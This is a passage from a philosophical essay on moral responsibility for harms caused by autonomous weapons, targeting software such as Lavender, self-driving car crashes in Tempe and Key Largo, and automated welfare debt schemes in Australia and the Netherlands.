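Simpson and Müller use an analogy from engineering to assess the responsibility of a careful officer. Suppose a bridge can carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the worst flood in 300 years sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed for other things. Their term for the reliability a system ought to have is "tolerance level". If the right level for a weapon allowed it to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

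The obvious objection is that the non-combatants never agreed to this, and that the army is protecting its own soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller answer it with an example that they take partly from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a small chance of dying, and a government can choose among several policies:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
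| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the sake of everyone else. Policy G distributes the risk unequally too, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G. The soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and enemy non-combatants would face less than they would from a human army. They permit the weapons only if this is true and the risk to non-combatants is as low as technology can make it.

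An average over all a country's non-combatants could still hide a policy like F. The colonel's system worked well in a city and badly among farmers, so it might have made civilians safer on the whole while putting the farmers in more danger. Lenman's principle is that precautions should aim at the safety of each person affected, which suggests that the army should estimate the farmers' risk separately. It should count attacks as well as errors per attack, since a general who risks none of his own soldiers may attack more often.

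Simpson and Müller think that non-combatants killed by a weapon that passes these tests still had a claim. They borrow Judith Thomson's distinction between violating a right, which is wrong, and infringing one, which may be justified. The army infringed the non-combatants' right not to be attacked, even though the weapon was permissible, and this is a clear case of moral residue. Simpson and Müller also say that a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate and still owe those patients compensation. An army would presumably owe at least as much to the family of someone it killed.

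Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes Sparrow's claim that the commander lacks control. He proposes that a commander controls an outcome if:

1. there is an order she can give, such that
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

If an officer orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound, she controls whether the compound is destroyed. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target, she doesn't control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed something else, or nothing. But she does control whether anyone in the region faces that risk. Himmelreich compares her to a killer with two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random.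 The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but that hardly makes him less responsible.

The killer wants somebody to die, but the commander may not. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but people can ask why he took the risk, and he has to answer.

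This is a good reply to Sparrow, but in effect the commander controls only the decision to deploy. Himmelreich describes what she controls as the outcome that some targets are bombed or none are, which would be true whatever she did unless it also included sending out the weapon. Suppose two majors send identical weapons into neighbouring valleys on equally good evidence, and only one weapon kills surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich's account makes both majors responsible only for taking the risk. But the dead soldiers' families have a reason to question the major whose weapon killed them, and only she can feel agent-regret about those deaths. Kiener's strict answerability, which requires a person to have contributed to an actual harm, explains this difference better.

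Commanders also rarely act alone. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, describes a soldier who reports a man digging, apparently to bury a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts conclude that the soldier is right, the crew's commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller holds that they killed the man together and are jointly responsible. He applies the same idea to weapons that behave unpredictably. If such a weapon does unjust harm, he holds that politicians and commanders who knew or should have known it was unpredictable are morally responsible, and that its designers, makers and operators share that responsibility.

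Miller thinks lethal weapons with no human in or on the loop are unacceptable. He would allow a weapon with a human on the loop where nothing else would work. An example is a squadron attacking a warship far from any civilians, with too many aircraft for the crew to aim at one by one. The commanders who decided to use the weapon are jointly responsible for what it does, and the operator is responsible if he fails to override it when he should.

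He also points out that armed forces can assign such responsibilities beforehand, by making it somebody's job to verify a target or stop an attack. That seems the most useful part of his account, provided the person can do the job. Suppose sixty aircraft are approaching and one belongs to an ally, but the screen shows all sixty as hostile. An operator who lets the weapon fire has done what any careful operator would do. If the commanders tested the weapon properly and had no better defence, they knew such a mistake was possible and had good reason to accept the risk. They ought to answer for the allied pilot's death, but it is hard to see what anyone could blame them for.

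### Taking responsibility by choice

Champagne and Tonkens think a general or a president could volunteer for the blame by signing what they call a "blank check" before an army deployed autonomous weapons. She would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, even if she had no other causal connection to the harm. The agreement would be a condition of her office, in exchange for its prestige, and she could take credit for anything admirable the weapons did.

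Champagne and Tonkens compare a general who signs for the weapons to a patient who consents to a risky treatment and to a ship's captain who accepts blame for her officers' actions. They argue that a general who might go to prison would insist on thorough tests, and that if nobody was willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons. They don't endorse the weapons, and want to show only that Sparrow overlooked a fair way to hold somebody responsible.

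The general could not complain that the army had surprised her, but Kiener argues that her signature cannot make her deserve blame or punishment. To blame someone is to attribute a fault to them. If the general was careful, signing a document does not give her a fault, and if she was careless, she deserves blame whether she signed or not. Punishment has the same problem, because a criminal sentence condemns the offender. Announcing that we deserve hatred does not make it fitting, and Kiener thinks the same is true of blame.

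Kiener points out that strict criminal liability, which punishes people who were not at fault, is mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, and that the law usually puts the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. A general whose weapon massacres prisoners would bear a terrible stigma, and she is not the main beneficiary of her country's wars. Making the scheme more voluntary would not fix it. If she has to sign to keep her post, she has little control over what the army may later punish her for, and if she can refuse whenever she likes, there may be nobody to punish.

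The objection succeeds against blame and punishment, but an army could still adopt part of the proposal. Champagne and Tonkens include loss of rank or office among the penalties, and an army can remove a general without condemning her, as the US Navy might remove a blameless captain. The risk of removal would still give her a strong reason to test the weapons well.

Kiener's alternative is for the officer to take on answerability. He models this on the philosopher David Owens's theory of promising, which holds that we have an interest in controlling what other people are obliged to do. A promise gives us some of that control because we can hold the other person to it or release them. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, not just offered one out of kindness, and in being able to release the person who owes it. An officer who says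 she will answer for a strike gives the families this power over her.

She can do this before or after the strike, but she must have had some part in making or using the weapon. If an official with no connection to it volunteered, the families might feel insulted. Kiener thinks she may even have a duty to volunteer if the harm is grave and nobody else could do it meaningfully. An army could also require officers to accept answerability as a condition of command.

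Volunteering to answer works where the "blank check" fails, because an officer can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. But the families' interest may be strong enough to oblige her to answer whether or not she volunteers, in which case volunteering adds nothing. It is more useful in the modest role Kiener now gives it, settling which of many answerable people should come forward.

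An officer's promise to answer for an attack is also worth little if the records are secret or nobody can work out why the weapon attacked, because she can then explain only why she sent it.

### Whether operators would suffer

What officers would feel is less clear than what they owe. Soldiers who kill may suffer moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Some people expect autonomous weapons to help, since fewer soldiers might suffer this harm if a machine did the killing. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar accept in *A Taste of Armageddon* that autonomous weapons could in principle spare soldiers moral injury.

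Alexander, a US Navy chaplain and former infantry officer, expects some operators to suffer anyway. He thinks they may become so "enmeshed" with their weapons that they feel responsible for what the weapons do. His first argument comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool together form a new agent. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say that the chimpanzee and the stick together "reach" it. Alexander thinks a Marine and a rifle are like this. The Marine can't control the bullet after firing but still feels responsible for where it lands, and the operator of an autonomous weapon may feel the same.

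He also draws on research about bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, held something like funerals for destroyed ones, and asked engineers to repair a damaged robot instead of replacing its parts. A few risked their lives to protect them. Alexander then returns to Williams's lorry driver, and to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while she is only a passenger. If they feel the weight of a death they could not prevent, an operator whose weapon kills civilians may feel it too.

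The lorry driver is the most convincing of these comparisons. The evidence about robots is weaker than it looks. A soldier who mourns a robot has lost something like a comrade, but we don't usually feel guilty about what our comrades do. He might even find it easier to blame the robot. Alexander also quotes a paper in which Victoria Groom and colleagues say that people may feel a robot is part of themselves when they operate it remotely, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. This suggests people would be less enmeshed with an autonomous weapon than with an ordinary drone.

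Alexander's enmeshment also differs from Goetze's moral entanglement. Goetze argues that certain ties give people a reason to take responsibility, whereas Alexander predicts that people will feel responsible. An operator might feel terrible about an attack she had nothing to do with, or feel nothing about one she carelessly allowed. Moral injury is also different from agent-regret. Its symptoms include misplaced guilt, shame, drinking and suicide, and a decent operator could regret a death for the rest of her life without any of these.

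Alexander is right that the harm might come from having the decision taken away. He cites Galliott's suggestion that a weapon may morally injure its operator if it prevents her from ensuring that it kills justly. She would resemble Jameton's nurses, who knew what they ought to do but could not do it. To protect her, an army would have to give her real power to stop the weapon, not just relieve her of the killing.

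He is less fair to Cappuccio and colleagues, who he says think it is ethically imperative to replace soldiers with machines. They actually ask whether armies have such an obligation, and they weigh the benefit against the risk of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose moral abilities they no longer use. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) argues that delegating decisions to kill erodes soldiers' ethics in this way. If so, the weapons might protect soldiers from moral injury partly by making them worse at noticing when something is wrong, and a low rate of distress would not be a good sign.

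### The evidence from drone crews

The most similar group to study is the crews who fly armed drones by remote control. They may be thousands of miles from their targets, but a former commander of an American drone base described the real distance as the 18 inches between the eye and the screen. A crew may watch a man for a long time before killing him, and then see the result in detail.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared medical records from late 2003 to the end of 2011 for 709 US Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 mental health diagnoses or counselling episodes per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the pilots of manned aircraft. This gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in age, length of service, number of deployments and earlier mental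 health problems.

Other work is less reassuring. Alexander quotes a 2021 article in which Rajiv Saini and colleagues report that studies have consistently found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of manned aircraft. "Consistently" can't be right, given what Otto and Webber found. A medical review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, reports that drone operators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) about as often as some combat troops, and sometimes more often. It cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues, who found PTSD in 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators within 24 months.

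That figure means little until we know how often similar soldiers in other jobs developed PTSD over the same period. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of 41 Israeli drone operators at a single base, has the same limitation. Most of the operators had wartime experience, but the researchers compared them only with one another, by traits such as age and length of service, so they could not tell whether flying drones was harder on people than flying crewed aircraft.

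Studies that count diagnoses in medical records may also miss pilots who avoid doctors for fear of losing their flying status, while surveys of symptoms can pick up distress that would never lead to a diagnosis. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that physical distance protects people from the psychological effects of killing, but it is much less clear that drone crews fare worse than other pilots.

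We can learn even less from it about autonomous weapons. As Alexander acknowledges, people in a drone crew identify the target, decide to attack and fire. An autonomous weapon would take away those decisions but might leave an operator watching the same deaths on a screen. Autonomy may help crews a great deal if they suffer because of what they chose, but not much if they suffer because of what they see. To find out, researchers would need to compare crews who watch similar strikes, some ordered by people and some chosen by the weapon. Since PTSD is not moral injury, they would have to ask about shame and betrayal as well as nightmares.

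### The Lavender lists in Gaza

Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, only helps to decide whom to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Its users are closer to Sparrow's fighter pilot with his labelled icons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. The Guardian also published their accounts.

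According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 names. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved it for wide use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

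A single officer who spent 20 seconds on each person and worked forty hours a week could have approved the whole list in just over five weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. Some reportedly had the same name as a militant, or a telephone that had once belonged to one. The officers also said that the army usually bombed the men at home, and that in the first weeks it was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The 10 per cent includes only people whom the system wrongly marked, so it leaves out those civilians.

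The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were few and anonymous, and outsiders could not inspect the system or its records. An inquiry with access to the records could establish how long each approval took and what the analyst had looked at.

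Whichever account is true, there is no responsibility gap of Sparrow's kind. If analysts examined every target independently, they are responsible for their judgements, and using Lavender does not excuse a careless one. If they had 20 seconds and instructions to trust the list, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who approved that procedure, set the score threshold and decided how many civilians they were willing to kill, because those were human decisions and none was unpredictable.

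If the officers' account is accurate, agent-regret would not be enough for the authorisers either. They would have known that roughly one name in ten was wrong and removed the check that might have caught the errors. Simpson and Müller require an army to make the risk to non-combatants as low as it can, and this army already knew how to check the intelligence behind a name. Guilt would be fitting for whoever stopped requiring that check. An officer with a queue of names and no authority to slow down has more of an excuse, but he knew how little he was checking, and he could have objected.

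One of the officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said, and that made it easier. His reaction is closer to the relief that Cappuccio and colleagues thought possible than to the enmeshment Alexander describes. But he and five other officers also chose to tell a journalist what they had done. Officers who felt nothing had less reason to come forward, so six interviews can't show how common either reaction was.

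## Fatal crashes with the car's automation in control

Unlike an officer using Lavender, who had one name after another to approve, a person supervising a self-driving car may have nothing to do for hours, then have to notice within a few seconds that the car is about to hit somebody. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a test car for Uber, the ride-hailing company, in Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon.

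Vasquez and McGee had both taken their eyes off the road, so neither was blameless like Williams's lorry driver. But other people had designed the cars and decided how much to rely on a human to catch the cars' mistakes. Prosecutors in Arizona charged Vasquez but not Uber, while a civil jury in Florida divided the fault between McGee and Tesla.

### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software. Just before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road while Herzberg pushed her bicycle across it, outside a crosswalk.

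| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, then holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
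| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it was going, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. So although the software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car until it was almost too late.

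Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's braking avoided her in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but a British research group reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a crash dummy.

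The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it around that time.

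Her lawyers later gave a different account, reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The phone was out of view of the camera inside the car, so the video doesn't show which account is correct. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messages may have helped distract her, but she still wasn't watching the road.

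Uber forbade operators to use phones and had a camera pointing at each of them, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. In roughly ten months before the crash, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings. In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it test more cars with the same staff. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

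The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs.

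The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, though a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean "most to blame". The website Visual Expert says the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising how badly people supervise automation and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the cause. The two findings are compatible, because a tendency for attention to drift doesn't explain why somebody would look at a phone 23 times in three minutes. But it is hard to see why the NTSB called her distraction the cause and Uber's decisions only contributing factors, when working emergency brakes would probably have saved Herzberg too.

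The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. Its attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, and returned the case so that Maricopa County could consider other charges. By then, as Meyer (2019) reported, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

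In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

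### Naibel Benavides Leon's death in Key Largo

McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured.

Autopilot was steering, but Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's control of its speed by keeping his foot on the accelerator. If so, he was doing part of the driving, unlike Vasquez.

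McGee settled separately with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then took Tesla to trial. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way, but he did not deny his own part in the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that even the name "Autopilot" misled people about a system that only helps a driver.

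On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports a verdict of $243 million against Tesla. About $43 million of this was Tesla's share of the compensation, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant and deter others.

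Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. In February 2026 she refused, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

Several groups have sided with Tesla in the case. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to a legal duty to install features not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applies that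 limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a technology in the same way. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over the system, and people still think the technology is sound.

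One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, even though the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of the cooling water and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

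In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so steeply that the computer discarded its readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

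These operators made serious mistakes, so a person can be a moral crumple zone without being innocent. They receive too much blame because they are also blamed for what designers and managers did.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made its display show technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because investigators had months to find the error before the public heard about it, and partly because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. People are more likely to blame an operator when an accident is sudden and public and the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

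The Tempe crash fits this description. Within days, television stations were repeating a video of Vasquez glancing down and then gasping, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but Vasquez might face charges. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, says a moral crumple zone is "more than" a scapegoat. Designing a car that depended on Vasquez in every emergency was enough to make her take the blame, whether or not anyone at Uber planned it.

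### Whether the blame matched the control

Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, but she couldn't have made the software recognise Herzberg, switched the Volvo's braking back on or put a colleague in the next seat. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody in her position to respond instantly. Her job was to watch the road, where an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg in time. Expecting an instant response would be unreasonable if her job had been to react to the alert, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

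Uber controlled nearly everything else. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions and no longer delayed braking. Each car had two operators again, and a device that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

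Precautions are easy to think of after a death, as the judges in Bemba's appeal pointed out, but Uber knew before the crash that people cross roads in the wrong place. It trained its operators to expect this, and operators told the NTSB that they saw it routinely. Uber also knew that some operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused the managers of the same complacency as Vasquez, because they had removed the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

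So people who blamed Vasquez for not watching the road were blaming her for something she controlled. Endangerment also describes her conduct better than homicide does, because it is the crime of exposing somebody to a risk. She had less control over whether anyone would be crossing when she looked down. The nine operators whom Uber caught and retrained had taken similar risks, and none of them got a criminal record for it.

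The unfairness lay mainly in how the authorities treated everyone else. Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that road-safety campaigners feared justice would not be done if only the person behind the wheel had to account for the crash. A prosecutor could justify charging Vasquez by replying that a guilty person has no right to go free because others did, but that does not explain why nobody else should be held responsible after her conviction. The Tempe case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone in the limited sense that she deserved some blame and the criminal process ended with nobody else bearing any.

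McGee had more control than Vasquez. He owned the car, decided when to use Autopilot and, if Tesla is right, was pressing the accelerator. But Tesla named the system and decided how to advertise it. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the drive. Tesla's statement comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, since the human has legal responsibility but nothing to do. Unless McGee had seen the video, it is better evidence of Tesla's attitude than of his reasons for trusting the car.

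The Florida jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame, although McGee had admitted his fault. Nobody can say whether that was the right share, because there is no scale for comparing a driver's carelessness with a misleading product name. The percentages determine who pays how much, but they do not mean that McGee was only two-thirds as culpable as he would have been in an ordinary car.

The procedures in the two cases also differed. The Florida jurors could compare McGee's conduct with Tesla's and assign each a share of the fault. In Arizona, Uber's settlement meant that no civil jury would compare its conduct with Vasquez's, and after Polk's letter no criminal jury would either. Settling may well have been right for Herzberg's family, who were spared years of litigation, but it left Vasquez as the only defendant.

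### Regret and scapegoating

Guilt fits both Vasquez and McGee, because they should have been watching the road. They may also feel regret that goes beyond their fault. Vasquez might wish for the rest of her life that she had called in sick that evening, though going to work would not have been wrong if she had driven carefully. She could feel this and still believe that Uber was more to blame than she was.

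Other people can misuse this regret. After the verdict, Tesla's lawyers said that the plaintiffs had invented a story "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", as reported in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. McGee's admission is good evidence about his own conduct, but it is no evidence that Tesla's design and advertising were sound, which he was in no position to know. He confessed to trusting the technology too much, which also raises the question of who had encouraged him to trust it.

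Suppose Vasquez had never touched a phone but had fainted a few seconds before the crash. Herzberg would have died in the same way, and nobody would have blamed Vasquez. Everyone would have asked why she was alone and why the Volvo's emergency brakes were off. Uber's answers would have been the same as they are now, so it deserves any blame in the real case that it would have deserved in that one. People start to make Vasquez a scapegoat when they treat her phone use as an answer to those questions.

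The example does not reduce Vasquez's own fault. It would be a mistake to defend her by saying that the system killed Herzberg and she just happened to be in the car. Patricia's friends made a similar mistake when they told her that the motorcyclist's death was just an accident. Elish complains that a human in an automated system can become "simply a component", and a defence that leaves out what Vasquez did treats her as one. It would be more respectful to tell her that she should have been watching, and that Uber should have made sure one person's lapse could not kill anybody.

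Scapegoating may also make people less willing to admit what they did. If a company will quote an overseer's apology in its defence, the overseer has a reason not to apologise, and her lawyer will probably advise her not to. The victims' families then don't receive an acknowledgement that she might have wanted to give. An inquiry that examined the company's decisions before asking the overseer about hers would make it safer for her to be honest.

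### Whether a company can bear moral residue

When the NTSB published its findings, Uber said it regretted the crash, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A company has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, so Uber itself could not feel bad about Herzberg's death. If moral residue were only a feeling, Uber could have had none, and its statement would have been polite but untrue.

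But moral residue can also be a duty. We say that a company owes its staff wages and must keep its promises, so it seems able to owe something to people whose claims it has failed to meet. Herzberg had a claim not to face a danger that Uber could easily have reduced. Her death left Uber with reasons to explain what happened, make amends to her family and protect other people crossing the road.

Legal liability covers only part of Uber's duty after the crash, since no settlement could explain why Uber had thought one operator was enough. Uber gave the NTSB detailed data from the car, which supplied much of what the public knows about the crash. It also repaired many of the faults that contributed to Herzberg's death. A company can fulfil a duty to act from mixed motives, so these steps count even if Uber had to take them to continue testing.

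Companies can, however, sell the division that did the harm. In December 2020, three months after prosecutors charged Vasquez, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. Contracts can settle which company pays for earlier accidents, but they are unlikely to settle who should answer a relative who asks, years later, why the Volvo's brakes were off. Vasquez had no similar way to leave the crash behind. Longreads' *I'm the Operator* (2022) recommends an article by the journalist Lauren Smiley about the crash's toll on Vasquez.

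Only individuals at Uber can feel regret, including whoever decided to remove the second operator and whoever approved the one-second delay. Like Vasquez, they can feel agent-regret and perhaps guilt, but the NTSB does not name them and no prosecutor charged them. Talking only about what "Uber" regrets makes it easy for each of them to assume the regret is someone else's. They could at least explain their decisions to Herzberg's family.

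If the Eleventh Circuit removes the punitive damages from the Florida verdict but leaves the rest alone, Tesla will still be liable for about $43 million in compensation, but without the blame that punitive damages express. Angulo would still have reason to ask why the car let McGee keep using Autopilot while he was looking for his phone.

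## Governments that let computers accuse benefit claimants

A government that automates accusations against its citizens can harm hundreds of thousands of people over several years, mostly through the letters it sends. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits, using a calculation it had no legal right to use. In the same decade, the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and made them repay their childcare benefits, often because of small gaps in their paperwork.

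Robodebt used a fixed formula that anyone could have worked through on paper. The Dutch tax authority used both officials' decisions and a risk model that learned from earlier cases.

### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The tax office had only employers' figures, which often covered a whole year. As Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts* explains, the government added up what a person's employers had paid them in the year and multiplied the total by the share of the year they had spent on benefits. It then spread the result evenly over the fortnights they had been on benefits.

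Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits for 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. To simplify the real rules, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 a fortnight.

1. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 that year.
2. She was on benefits for half the year, so the computer attributes half the money, $13,000, to that period. This comes to $1,000 a fortnight.
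3. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only $50, so she appears to have received $450 too much each time.
4. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $5,850, to which the government adds a 10 per cent penalty.

She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while claiming. The formula is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that other benefit rules encouraged claimants to take irregular casual work, so the formula was likely to go wrong for people who did what the government wanted.

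The government did ask people to explain the difference before it raised a debt. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, describes this process in her overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt's planners wanted to cover 866,857 cases from three earlier years and left the claimants to find the evidence. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Many letters went to old addresses, and officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

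Responding could make things worse, because if the woman logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000, the computer could use her answer to raise the debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### How Dutch parents became suspects

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and the tax authority checks the details later. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on earlier applications to score the risk that new ones were incorrect. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored so high. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model factored in whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory.

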